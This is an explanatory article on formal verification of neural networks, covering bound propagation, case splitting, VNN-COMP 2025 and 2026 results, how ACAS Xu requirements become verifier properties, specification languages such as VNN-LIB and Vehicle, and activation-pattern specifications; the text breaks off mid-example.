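# Formal verification of neural networks and human understanding: why proofs are hard to read and how results can be made clear to engineers

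## What a neural network verifier does

Formal verification of neural networks is the attempt to prove mathematically that a trained network behaves acceptably on every input in some set. Testing checks only a sample of those inputs. A good score on ten thousand photographs is evidence that the network will handle the next one correctly, but it is not a guarantee, and a network can change its answer when pixels change by amounts too small to see. Verification methods developed from those that computer scientists created for ordinary programs and chips. Since 2020, researchers have compared their tools every year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP).

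In verification, a neural network is treated as a function from one list of numbers to another. The inputs might be five measurements of an aircraft's situation, or the 3,072 colour values of a small photograph. The network computes its output in layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of values from the previous layer, adds a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result, z. In verification work, this function is usually the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. A neuron is active when z is positive and inactive otherwise. Training adjusts the weights automatically to fit a set of examples, so no one picks individual weights or decides what each neuron is for.

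A verifier is a program that takes such a network and a property, which is a statement of the form "for all inputs x in the set X, the output f(x) lies in the set Y". X is usually a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input, and Y is usually a list of inequalities. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the competition's file format describes a counterexample, which is an input in X whose output lies outside Y, rather than the property the engineer hopes will hold. If the verifier shows that no counterexample exists, its verdict is "proved". If it finds one, the verdict is "violated". If it runs out of time or its method is too coarse, the property stays undecided.

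A verifier is sound if it never reports "proved" for a false property, and complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a definite verdict. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes descriptions supplied by the entrants, and PyRAT's developers claim that their tool is both sound and complete for ReLU networks. Of the two, soundness is the one that matters for safety, and it is easy to give up. SobolBox, another entrant that year, samples the inputs in a carefully chosen pattern and reports "proved" when the outputs it has found stay clear of the forbidden region. Its developers describe these verdicts as high-confidence but unsound. On 1,080 properties of small sentence classifiers, the organisers at first credited SobolBox with 795 proofs. When they also accepted counterexamples that fell short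 of a violation by no more than a millionth, 382 of those proofs were counted as wrong.

Researchers most often verify a property called local robustness. For a photograph x0 that the network labels "cat", X contains every image in which no colour value differs from x0 by more than a small number ε. The network is locally robust at x0 if it scores "cat" above every other label for every image in X. With ε = 1/255, a common choice, each colour value can change by at most one step on its scale of 256. Local robustness is appealing partly because researchers can specify it without defining a cat. It does not imply that the label is right, and it covers only images close to x0.

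### A proof by bounds

Consider a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, and two neurons in a row:

- b1 = x1 − x2 and f1 = ReLU(b1)
- b2 = −2·f1 and y = ReLU(b2)

Let x1 range over [2, 3] and x2 over [−1, 1]. The property is that the output y never lies in [0.25, 0.5].

Bound propagation computes, layer by layer, limits within which each neuron's value must lie. The value b1 is smallest when x1 is smallest and x2 is largest, which gives 2 − 1 = 1, and largest in the opposite corner, which gives 3 − (−1) = 4. So b1 lies in [1, 4]. Because this interval is entirely positive, the ReLU leaves it unchanged, and f1 also lies in [1, 4]. Multiplying by −2 gives [−8, −2] for b2. That interval is entirely negative, so y = 0, which is outside [0.25, 0.5]. Two subtractions and two multiplications therefore prove that none of the infinitely many allowed inputs gives an output in that range. The same method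 works for a neuron with any number of inputs. The lower limit of a weighted sum uses the lower limit of every input with a positive weight and the upper limit of every input with a negative weight, and the upper limit uses the reverse.

The word "verified" blurs the difference between knowing that a property holds, having a proof of it, and understanding why it holds. Someone who sees only the verdict knows that the property holds, provided that the verifier is sound and has no bug. Someone who also has the four intervals has a proof, and can check it line by line without trusting the program that produced it. (Some verifiers can also write out such a record, called a proof certificate, for large networks.) Even with the proof, a reader may not understand why the property holds. In this example, f1 comes out of a ReLU, so it is never negative; b2 is −2 times f1, so it is never positive;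 and y is therefore 0 for any two inputs, inside the box or outside it. A reader of the intervals would instead conclude that the property holds because x1 always exceeds x2 by at least 1. The proof is correct, but it encourages this mistake by using limits on the inputs that have no part in the real reason. Anybody can spot this in a network with two neurons, but nobody will spot it by reading the intervals for a hundred thousand.

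### What the intervals lose

Interval arithmetic looks more precise on the toy network than it is on real ones. If two neurons both equal the same input x, which lies in [0, 1], their difference is always 0. Interval arithmetic uses only the two ranges, so it has to allow for one neuron being at 1 while the other is at 0, and it returns [−1, 1]. It loses the information that the two values move together. In a real network most neurons depend on the same inputs, so some of this loss occurs at nearly every weighted sum, and the limits tend to widen from layer to layer. They remain sound but become too wide to prove anything.

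One remedy is to carry linear expressions in the inputs instead of numbers, so that x − x cancels. The ReLU complicates this because its graph bends at zero. If a neuron's weighted sum z can lie anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number u, no single linear expression equals ReLU(z) over that range. The verifier therefore encloses the graph between two straight lines, u(z − l)/(u − l) above and αz below, where the slope α is between 0 and 1. This is called a linear relaxation. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won VNN-COMP in 2025 and 2026, tunes such lines by numerical optimisation to make the final limits as tight as it can.

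The lines can give a tighter bound than intervals. For example, let x lie in [−1, 1], and let p = ReLU(x) and q = ReLU(−x). The sum p + q is the absolute value of x, so it never exceeds 1. Intervals give p and q a range of [0, 1] each, so they limit the sum only to 2. The upper lines are (x + 1)/2 for p and (1 − x)/2 for q. When they are added, x cancels, which gives a limit of exactly 1.

Another property of the same two neurons is that p − q − x never exceeds 0.25. This is true because p − q equals x for every x, so the expression is always 0. But at x = 0 the straight lines allow p to be 0.5 while q is 0, and no choice of slopes brings the expression's upper bound below 0.5, so the relaxation cannot determine that the property is true.

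Splitting on the sign of x resolves this. If x ≥ 0, then p = x and q = 0, so the expression is x − 0 − x = 0. If x ≤ 0, then p = 0 and q = −x, so the expression is 0 + x − x = 0. Within each case, p and q are linear in x, so the linear expressions are exact.

A neuron needs no split if its limits already lie on one side of zero, as they did in the toy network. Each of the other neurons may double the number of cases, so n undecided neurons can give 2^n cases, or about a million for twenty neurons. The ACAS Xu networks, a long-standing test case that issues turn advisories to aircraft, have 300 neurons each, and 2^300 is about 2 × 10^90. Verifiers avoid checking that many cases by recomputing the limits after every split, discarding each case in which the property is already proved, and splitting only what remains. This procedure is called "branch and bound", and it works well on ACAS Xu.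 When the benchmark was new, runs took from seconds to days and some never finished. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues report, three tools settled all 186 properties with a time limit of under two minutes for each.

The 2026 competition also gives a rough measure of how much splitting helps. One of the organisers entered a deliberately minimal tool, SuperSimple, which searches for counterexamples and then applies linear relaxations, without case splits. It proved 544 properties, while the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982. Some of that gap comes from other refinements in α,β-CROWN, but splitting is the main thing SuperSimple lacks.

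This makes the proofs hard to read. A proof by case splits is a tree, and each of its leaves is a combination such as "neuron 41 active, neuron 7 inactive, neuron 203 active" with a set of limits attached. An engineer would seldom have drawn those distinctions. The size of the tree also depends on how the network is written, not only on what it computes. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen built a program, Relusplitter, that rewrites a network so that neurons that used to be safely active or inactive no longer are, while the output for every input stays the same. The rewriting makes the property harder to verify, so a good part of a long proof can come from the way the network was written rather than from what makes the property true.

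### How hard the problem is in the worst case

Probably no method can avoid the exponential number of cases in general. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers can be checked quickly given the evidence, and an NP-complete problem is as hard as any problem in that class.

Edoardo Manino's SAT ReLU, a benchmark in the competition, turns logic puzzles into networks. Each puzzle is a 3-SAT formula, a list of clauses such as "A or B or not D", and solving it means choosing true or false for each variable so that every clause holds. A formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with v inputs between 0 and 1, c + 2v hidden neurons and two outputs. One construction that fits these numbers uses one neuron per clause. For the clause above, the neuron computes ReLU(d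 − a − b), which is 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds, as long as the inputs are exactly 0 or 1. The output y1 is 1 minus the sum of all the clause neurons, so it reaches 1 only if every clause holds. To rule out fractional inputs, two more neurons per variable compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between, and y2 adds these up. An input with y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≤ 0 exists exactly when the formula has a solution. A verifier that was always fast would therefore solve 3-SAT, and every other problem in NP, fast.

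It follows that unless P = NP, which few complexity theorists expect, no sound and complete verifier is efficient on every network. A tool has to leave some properties undecided or take very long to decide them. When a property is violated, a counterexample is always short evidence, and anyone can check it by running it through the network. There is no guarantee of equally short evidence that a property holds. If NP differs from co-NP (the class of problems whose "no" answers are quick to check), as most theorists also believe, then some true properties of networks have no short proof in any format, and no rewriting or clever presentation will make their proofs brief enough to read.

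But these statements describe the worst case and don't predict what will happen with any particular network. In 2026, four tools settled all 100 of the SAT ReLU instances, which have up to 100 variables.

### The contrast with ordinary programs

Proofs about ordinary software can also be long and dull, but they concern quantities that somebody introduced for a reason. Suppose a program uses a loop to add up a list of prices. To prove that the result is right, a verifier needs a loop invariant, a statement that is true before and after every pass through the loop. Here the invariant is "total is the sum of the first i prices". The programmer chose the names "total", "i" and "prices" and had a purpose for each. The invariant is also the reason the program works, and a reviewer can check whether it matches what the customer asked for. Invariants that a tool finds by itself are often uglier,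 and some variables in real programs mean very little, even though somebody had a reason to introduce them.

The corresponding statement in a proof about a network is that the value of neuron 41 in the third layer lies between −0.7 and 2.3. The neuron has no name because nobody assigned it a function. It may respond to something a person would recognise, to a mixture of such things, or to nothing describable. The proof is still valid, but a reviewer has nothing to compare it with.

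The two fields also differ in what they require verifiers to produce. The yearly contest for program verifiers also evaluates validators, which are programs that check the "witness" a verifier produces. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C Java and SV LIB* (2026) reports on the contest's fifteenth edition. VNN-COMP requires evidence only for "violated" verdicts. Ladner and colleagues list proofs of "proved" verdicts as a longer-term goal.

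### What verifiers could settle in 2025 and 2026

Eight teams entered VNN-COMP 2025 and one withdrew. The organisers ran the tools on 16 regular benchmarks, which are those that at least half the participants voted to include, and 9 extended ones. α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 of the 2,699 regular instances, or 95%. The July 2026 edition had 11 teams with 13 tools, 24 regular benchmarks and 6 extended ones, and α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 regular instances, or 94%. Seven benchmarks had moved up from the extended track and a new one consists largely of deliberately hard cases, so the slightly lower share does not indicate a decline. The table gives the 2026 verdicts of α,β-CROWN, the winner, on a selection from the regular track.

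| Benchmark | What the property concerns | Parameters | Proved | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | Rephrased sentences keep their class | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | Turn advisories to aircraft | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| ML4ACOPF | Power-grid limits hold within a tolerance | 4,000–680,000 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| ViT | Local robustness, small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
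| Traffic signs | Local robustness, networks with two-valued weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Local robustness, 100 image classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGGNet16 | Local robustness, large images | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

In other benchmarks, the verifier checks whether an estimate of a component's remaining life moves in the right direction when its inputs change, whether the error of a database index stays bounded, or whether a controller keeps a small drone stable.

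The overall share may mislead. safeNLP supplies 1,080 of the 3,373 instances, and its networks have a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. Without it, the winner's share falls to 91%. The safeNLP proofs also do not cover the language model that turns each sentence into 30 numbers. CIFAR-100 and ViT are biased in the opposite direction, because their proposers removed the images that simple bound propagation could handle. Their rows therefore look worse than they would for a random sample of images. Parameter count is also a poor guide to difficulty. The winner settled every VGGNet16 property but failed on 77 vision transformer instances, even though VGGNet16 is about two thousand times the size of those transformers. This is partly because some VGGNet16 properties let only one pixel vary.

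Many of the networks were also trained in ways meant to make them easier to verify, which lowers their accuracy. For one of the new benchmarks, Konstantin Kaulen trained image classifiers specifically for provable robustness. One of these classifiers correctly labelled 85% of the test images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. α,β-CROWN proved that the correct label was robust at ε = 2/255 for 60% of the test images. Another 14% were still undecided after 1,000 seconds each.

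A verifier's verdict can be wrong. For the 2025 competition, the α,β-CROWN team supplied 50 properties with hidden counterexamples, so a verifier that reported "proved" for any of them probably had a bug. NeuralSAT, which finished second overall that year, reported "proved" for 12 of them, and CORA, which finished fourth, for 18. Many verifiers also treat the network as if it computed with exact real numbers, but hardware rounds, and Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that broke a property on one machine but not on another. In 2026 the organisers fixed a reference environment and stopped letting borderline counterexamples overturn another tool's proof. This makes the scoring reproducible, but the organisers acknowledge that the verdict in borderline cases still depends on the machine.

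The developers of Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, built it over two months, mostly by directing an AI coding assistant. It settled 3,108 regular instances, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers against it, compared with one against the winner. An Australian entry, ACT, is harder to judge. It reported "proved" for all 200 vision-transformer properties, 77 more than α,β-CROWN did. ACT may contain a much better method for transformers, or it may contain a bug; the organisers penalised ten of its answers on other benchmarks. Another tool was unlikely to contradict ACT's transformer results, because the benchmark's proposers had already removed the images for which they could find a counterexample. ACT received full marks for the benchmark because the rules accept a "proved" verdict unless somebody produces a counterexample.

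## Turning an engineer's requirement into a property of numbers

A verifier proves only the property it receives. If that property differs from what the engineer had in mind, a correct proof can still support a false belief about the system. This happens even with the ACAS Xu networks, which are among the simplest safety-critical networks.

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first stored its advice in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, then explored replacing the table with 45 small networks that need less than three megabytes. Each network has five inputs: the distance and direction to another aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading relative to that of the unmanned aircraft, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right, and the system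 selects the one with the lowest score. It chooses which of the 45 networks to use based on its previous advisory and the time left until the aircraft lose their vertical separation.

### One requirement in three forms

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) tested ten properties of these networks. In English, property 3 is that "clear of conflict" never gets the lowest score when the intruder is straight ahead and coming towards the aircraft. The table shows this wording beside the limits in physical units and the limits that a verifier reads.

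| Input | English | Physical limits | Normalised limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | – | 1,500 to 1,800 ft | −0.30353 to −0.29855 |
| Direction of intruder | "directly ahead" | −0.06 to 0.06 rad | −0.00955 to 0.00955 |
| Heading of intruder | "moving towards" | 3.10 to 3.1416 rad | 0.49338 to 0.5 |
| Own speed | – | 980 to 1,200 ft/s | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Intruder's speed | – | 960 to 1,200 ft/s | 0.3 to 0.5 |

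Networks learn better when their inputs have similar sizes, so the developers subtracted a typical value from each input and divided the result by the input's range. For 1,500 feet this gives (1,500 − 19,791.091)/60,261, or −0.30353. The verifier uses only the last column and the condition that output 0 is not the smallest of the five outputs.

Three of the five limits have no counterpart in the English sentence, and they restrict the property to encounters in which the advice comes too late to make much difference. The two aircraft close at 1,940 feet per second or more, so from 1,800 feet they meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn of 3 degrees per second moves the aircraft about 20 feet sideways. The property also covers only half of these encounters. A heading of π radians (3.1416) is exactly opposite to the aircraft's own, and the limit of 3.10 allows a deviation of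 up to 2.4 degrees, but only to one side. An intruder that deviates by one degree to the other side has a heading of about −3.12, which is outside the set.

The English sentence also leaves out altitude. Katz and colleagues proved property 3 for 42 networks and did not test the other three. Those three are used when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will stay vertically separated for about a minute or longer. The paper gives no reason for the exclusion, but an obvious one is that aircraft that pass each other within a second at different heights are not in conflict. VNN-COMP applies the property to all 45 networks. The software company MathWorks ran the same benchmark in *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks* and found the property violated for exactly those three.

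Property 2 had a similar history. It requires that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is distant and slow. Katz and colleagues found violations in 35 networks, but these turned out to be acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory. In MathWorks' run, properties 2 and 3 together account for 42 violations. Ladner and colleagues' report on the July 2026 competition lists 47 violations found by the winning tool across the whole benchmark. So most of the "violated" verdicts for ACAS Xu probably reflect an overly broad requirement rather than bad advice.

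Different people can also turn the same sentence into different numbers. Property 4 concerns an intruder directly ahead that is flying away more slowly than the aircraft behind it. Katz and colleagues let the intruder's speed range from 700 to 800 feet per second, while MathWorks' table uses 0 to 400. Both ranges fit the English sentence, though they don't overlap.

Somebody seems to have chosen the limits in property 1 as round numbers in the network's normalised units, then converted them into feet and feet per second. The property applies when the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away, which is an odd distance for an engineer to choose. After normalisation it becomes 0.6, and the two speed limits, 1,145 and 60 feet per second, become 0.45 and −0.45.

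Properties can also misinterpret a network's outputs. MathWorks multiplied the networks' scores by −1 so that the highest score wins, as is usual in its software, and reworded every property to match. Checking the original property 3 on the converted networks would test whether "clear of conflict" is ever the worst option. The file would look normal, and a verifier would return a result without an error.

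### The embedding gap

Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle*, call this kind of difficulty the embedding gap. The requirement is about objects and quantities in the world, and the verifier's property is about entries in a vector. Write e for the function that turns physical quantities into the network's input vector, f for the network, and u for the function that turns its output back into something physical. The rest of the system uses the combination of all three. A complete safety argument then has three steps:

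1. The network f satisfies a property of vectors.
2. Any network that satisfies this property, once combined with e and u, satisfies a property of physical quantities.
3. Any component that satisfies the physical property makes the whole system safe.

Neural network verifiers handle step 1, and interactive theorem provers, in which a person guides a proof and the software checks it, handle step 3. Neither is good at step 2, because verifiers cannot reason about arbitrary conversion code, and a person using a theorem prover would have to write out a property with thousands of inputs by hand. Strictly speaking, the embedding gap is the lack of a practical method for step 2.

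The paper's example is a car on a straight road 6 metres wide in a cross-wind. The car must never leave the road, as long as the wind speed shifts by at most 1 unit per time step and the position sensor is never off by more than 0.25 metres. The controller receives the current reading x and the previous reading y, and returns a change in velocity, c. Step 3 works if c + 2x − y lies strictly between −1.25 and 1.25 whenever both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre (half the road's width plus the sensor error). Daggitt and colleagues proved this step in the theorem prover Agda, by induction over the time steps.

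The network, however, receives rescaled inputs, x0 = (x + 4)/8 and x1 = (y + 4)/8, so ±3.25 metres becomes 0.09375 and 0.90625. Substituting x = 8·x0 − 4 and y = 8·x1 − 4 turns c + 2x − y into c + 16·x0 − 8·x1 − 4. A counterexample is therefore an input for which c + 16·x0 − 8·x1 is at most 2.75 or at least 5.25. These numbers appear in the two queries sent to the verifier, and a reader could not tell from them that the subject is a road. The paper calls the example a toy, but it completes all three steps. For ACAS Xu, Katz and colleagues completed only the first step and left it to future work to show that following the networks' advice prevents collisions.

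Requirements about sensor readings are fairly easy to translate into numbers. Each entry in the vector stands for one quantity, and simple arithmetic converts a range in feet into a range in the network's units. Engineers can reverse the conversion to check the range and correct any mistake they find.

Categories are harder to express as numbers. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) gives the example of an input that is either "yes" or "no", coded as 1 and 0. An exact property would have to treat the two values as separate cases, and every such choice greatly increases the computation needed for verification. Engineers therefore usually let the input range over everything from 0 to 1. A proof over that range is still valid because it covers both real values. But the verifier may report a violation at 0.97, a value the input can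 never take.

With images and text, e is no longer arithmetic. A camera, the lighting and the scene turn "a pedestrian is crossing" into perhaps 150,000 colour values, and no list of inequalities on those values picks out the images with a pedestrian in them. Most points in the vector space are not pictures of anything. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that there is usually no precise definition of the inputs a network will really meet, so researchers fall back on local robustness around the training examples, which covers pedestrians only in images that closely resemble ones somebody has already labelled. Text adds a further problem, since another network often produces the vector and most vectors correspond to no sentence. Daggitt and colleagues accept that their method does not easily carry over to language and vision, where nobody has a clear criterion of correctness to begin with. (Some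 researchers try to build such criteria from concepts that a second network has learned.)

### ONNX and VNN-LIB

Most verifiers take two files. An ONNX file (Open Neural Network Exchange) holds the network as a graph of operations, such as multiplying by a matrix or applying a ReLU, together with the trained weights. A VNN-LIB file holds the property. In the older version of the format, property 3 looks roughly like this, with the digits shortened:

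```
(assert (>= X_0 -0.30353))
(assert (<= X_0 -0.29855))
   ... eight more lines for X_1 to X_4 ...
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_1))
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_2))
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_3))
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_4))
```

X_0 is the distance and Y_0 is the score for "clear of conflict", but neither meaning appears in the file. The format describes a counterexample, so the last four lines negate the requirement by making "clear of conflict" the lowest score. The writer has to do this negation by hand, and forgetting it would swap the meanings of "proved" and "violated".

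Cordeiro and colleagues, who include developers of several verifiers and of both languages discussed below, listed shortcomings of VNN-LIB and ONNX. VNN-LIB had neither a defined syntax nor a formal semantics, meaning a mathematical definition of what a file means. ONNX also lacked a formal semantics, and its documentation covered the convolution operator, a basic part of image networks, in one uninformative sentence. A VNN-LIB file had to list every input separately, so stating local robustness for one small image took a couple of thousand lines, compared with one line of mathematics. A file could refer to only one network, so it could not express properties such as "the retrained network gives nearly the same answers as the old one" unless somebody first merged the two networks into one. Nor could it refer to neurons inside the network or to a dataset.

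Matthew Daggitt announced version 2.0 of the VNN-LIB language in December 2025, in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) sets out its theory. The language now has a formal grammar, rules for number types and a formal semantics. The team also wrote all three in Agda to check that they are consistent. A file can declare several networks and state that two of them are identical or have the same structure, so a requirement can compare a network before and after retraining, or one network's outputs on two inputs. A file can also refer to values inside a network.

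ONNX still has no formal semantics. A working group has been developing one for a safety-related subset of ONNX since 2024, but had announced no release date by 2026. Roy and colleagues worked around this by listing what any network format must supply, including a function that gives the meaning of each network, and defining VNN-LIB relative to that list. A VNN-LIB property therefore has a precise meaning only if the network's meaning is also defined precisely.

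In version 2.0, engineers must also declare the inputs and outputs as "real" if they accept a verifier that ignores rounding. This declaration permits the verifier to return a result that may not hold on the actual hardware.

Assertions still refer to one element at a time, so files for images stay long, and the writer still has to describe the counterexample. Inputs can now have readable names, but the type system checks only number formats and dimensions, so it will reject 0.5 as an integer but accept metres in place of feet.

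### Writing the property in physical terms

Few people write VNN-LIB for a large network by hand. Vehicle is a language, with a compiler, in which an engineer writes the property in physical units and leaves the conversion to the machine. The following fragment condenses property 3 from Vehicle's tutorial, with some names changed:

```
normalise x = foreach i . (x ! i - mean ! i) / range ! i
scores x = acasXu (normalise x)

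headOn x =
  1500 <= x ! distance <= 1800 and
  -0.06 <= x ! direction <= 0.06 and
  x ! heading >= 3.10 and
  x ! ownSpeed >= 980 and x ! intruderSpeed >= 960

@property
neverClear : Bool
neverClear = forall x . inRange x and headOn x =>
  not (isLowest clearOfConflict (scores x))
```

The first line defines the function e. For each position i, it subtracts the typical value from the i-th entry of x and divides the result by the range. The next line defines the scores as the network's output for the converted input. The definition of "headOn" contains the physical limits from the table, with names in place of X_0 to X_4. The "@property" mark identifies what the compiler should get verified, and "Bool" means that the answer is true or false. The last two lines state that, for every head-on encounter x within the permitted ranges, "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score.

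The compiler then does what an engineer would otherwise do by hand. It negates the property, because the verifier searches for a counterexample. It solves the conversion equations to replace each physical quantity with the corresponding network input. If the negation contains an "or", it splits the problem into separate queries, which is why the car's controller needed two and property 3 needs one. It passes the queries to a verifier called Marabou and converts any counterexample back into physical units. Daggitt and colleagues proved in Agda that this translation is sound. The same source text can also generate a penalty for use in training, or a statement to import into a larger proof. Vehicle cannot verify anything that Marabou cannot, so it rejects non-linear conditions and tries to show the user where they came from.

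The soundness proof covers the compiler, not the text that the engineer gives it. For example, the tutorial mistakenly labels the distance as metres and the speeds as metres per second, where Katz and colleagues used feet. The numbers are the same, so the verdict is unaffected, but a reader would think that the property starts at 1,500 metres rather than 1,500 feet (457 metres).

The other mistake changes the property. When scaling the aircraft's own speed, the tutorial divides by 1,200, whereas the networks' developers divided by 1,100. A speed of 980 feet per second therefore becomes 0.275 instead of 0.3, which corresponds to 952.5 feet per second on the network's scale. The upper limit of 1,200 drops to about 1,154 in the same way, so a "proved" verdict would not cover speeds between those two values.

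The tutorial's run ended in "violated", with a counterexample in which the aircraft's own speed is 980. Under the original scaling, the network's input corresponded to a speed outside the property's limits. The verdict is still correct, because the tutorial happens to use one of the three networks on which MathWorks also found violations. Katz and colleagues excluded those three networks, so a newcomer who follows the tutorial sees advice that looks dangerous but probably isn't.

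CAISAR, a platform from the French Alternative Energies and Atomic Energy Commission, focuses on giving users access to many verifiers. Users write properties in an extended version of WhyML, a language for verifying ordinary programs, and CAISAR translates them for whichever verifier they name. In CAISAR's tutorial *Functional properties of ACAS-Xu*, Marabou timed out on property 1 after ten minutes, but another verifier, nnenum, proved it from the same source file. The limits in that tutorial are normalised and written to about sixty decimal places. In another CAISAR example, a function converts the network's inputs back into physical units and the property applies to the results. This is similar to Vehicle's approach, but the conversion runs in the opposite direction.

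The two tutorials also define "lowest" differently. In Vehicle's version, "clear of conflict" has the lowest score only if it is strictly below the other four. In CAISAR's code, a tie for lowest is enough. If "clear of conflict" and "weak left" tie at the bottom, property 3 holds in one tool and fails in the other. Exact ties are rare, but nobody could detect the difference from the English sentence or the verdict. A reviewer has a chance of noticing such differences if the language is readable, although people also make systematic errors in reading formal logic.

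### Requirements such as "causes no harm"

Everything so far has concerned a few measurable quantities. Researchers disagree about whether the same approach can extend to a requirement such as "the system causes no harm". *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Reluplex co-author Clark Barrett, makes the best-known case that it can. It proposes that an AI system in a safety-critical role should come with a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. In the car example, the world model describes the road, the wind and the sensor, and the specification is that the car stays on the road.

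Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof applies to a model of the world, and that what it guarantees about the physical world depends on how accurate the model is and how well anyone can measure the starting conditions. A proof that a system will not harm people would need a far more detailed model of human biology and behaviour than anybody can supply. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, answered such criticisms in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Defenders of the approach, who do not promise certainty about the world, argue that engineers already rely on guarantees relative to a model, that a model can be deliberately cautious where knowledge is poor, and that a monitor can switch to a safe fallback when events depart from the model.

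ACAS Xu supports part of the objection. Specialists wrote its properties for a system with only seven variables, yet the sentence about head-on encounters omitted one of them. The omission is easy to find, however, because the property is formal. The verifier identifies the three networks on which the property fails, and all three involve aircraft that are well separated in height. A vaguer requirement would not have produced this evidence. This favours the proposal for narrow uses where engineers can state acceptable outcomes as measurements, such as the distance between aircraft or the voltage in a power grid.

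Formal definitions of harm exist, but they are hard to apply to general-purpose AI systems. Under the definition that Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern published in 2022, an event harms a person, roughly, if it causes an outcome that is worse for that person than some default. Applying it requires a causal model of the situation, a measure of how good each outcome is for the person, and the default. An engineer could write down all three in an afternoon for a car on a straight road, but nobody knows how to write any of them for a general-purpose assistant that talks to millions of people.

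## Properties stated over learned concepts and neuron activations

Local robustness around labelled pictures, the usual substitute for a definition of "pedestrian", covers a new picture only if it falls inside a verified region. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2023) checked whether this happens on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small pictures of handwritten digits. They measured the distance between two pictures as the largest difference in any one pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. For one test picture of a 1, the closest training picture was 0.53 away. But the network labelled an altered copy of that training picture, only 0.2 away from the original, as an 8. The region in which the network is robust therefore ends well before the test picture, and even a better verifier could not extend it that far.

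Much of the trouble comes from the distance measure. Moving a pen stroke slightly to the left turns several pixels from black to white, which is enough to put the picture outside the region. The largest ε in the MNIST benchmarks of VNN-COMP 2021 was 0.05, and no two pictures of the same digit were that close. Regions of that size around the training pictures covered none of the test pictures. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, repeated the check with ε = 0.2 and also found none. So a proof of local robustness is evidence about small disturbances of known pictures, but provides very little evidence about new ones.

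### Activation patterns as specifications

Both papers replace the box of permitted inputs with an activation pattern, which lists some neurons that must be active and others that must be inactive. To extract the pattern for the digit 1, the researchers run every training picture of a 1 through the network and count how often each neuron is active. A neuron must be active if it was active for at least a share δ of the pictures, and inactive if it was active for at most 1 − δ of them. The other neurons can be in either state. The property is that every input that produces this pattern gets the label 1. Existing verifiers can handle such properties with little change, and they need no case split for a neuron whose state the pattern fixes.

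The choice of δ matters a great deal. The table adds up the 2023 counts for all ten digits, over 10,000 test pictures.

| δ | Pictures that follow their own digit's pattern | Matches with another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 778 | 0 |

Coverage falls quickly because a picture has to match every neuron on the lists. At δ = 0.99, each listed neuron may fail to match up to 1% of the training pictures, and these exceptions add up across more than 700 listed neurons.

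At that setting, the verifier Marabou proved the property for the digit 1 over all possible pictures. The pattern covers 959 of the 1,135 test pictures of a 1, or 84%. Geng and colleagues also proved that no input can follow the patterns of two digits. Neither result holds at δ = 1.00, where coverage is best. Some inputs then follow two patterns at once, and the network gives a different label to some inputs that follow the pattern for 1. The results were weaker on CIFAR-10, where the researchers had to combine patterns with regions around single images. At ε = 0.12, Marabou proved three of seven properties, each of which excluded only one wrong label.

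Geng and colleagues suggest that the verified pattern is, to some extent, a machine-checkable definition of the digit 1. This seems too generous, because the pattern refers to the network's own neurons. If a badly written 7 produces the pattern, the proof guarantees that the network will label the 7 as a 1. The pattern also doesn't predict anything about a new picture, because checking whether the picture follows it requires running the network, which also produces the label. A monitor could still use the pattern to check that label. But if an attacker alters a 1 so that the network labels it 8, the monitor would compare the picture with the pattern for 8, and the proofs do not rule out a match.

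Patterns are easier to interpret when the inputs have names. Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, had already used patterns to infer properties that nobody had written down. Their worked example has two inputs and two layers of neurons:

- a = ReLU(x1 − x2) and b = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- c = ReLU(0.5a − 0.2b) and d = ReLU(−0.5a + 0.1b)

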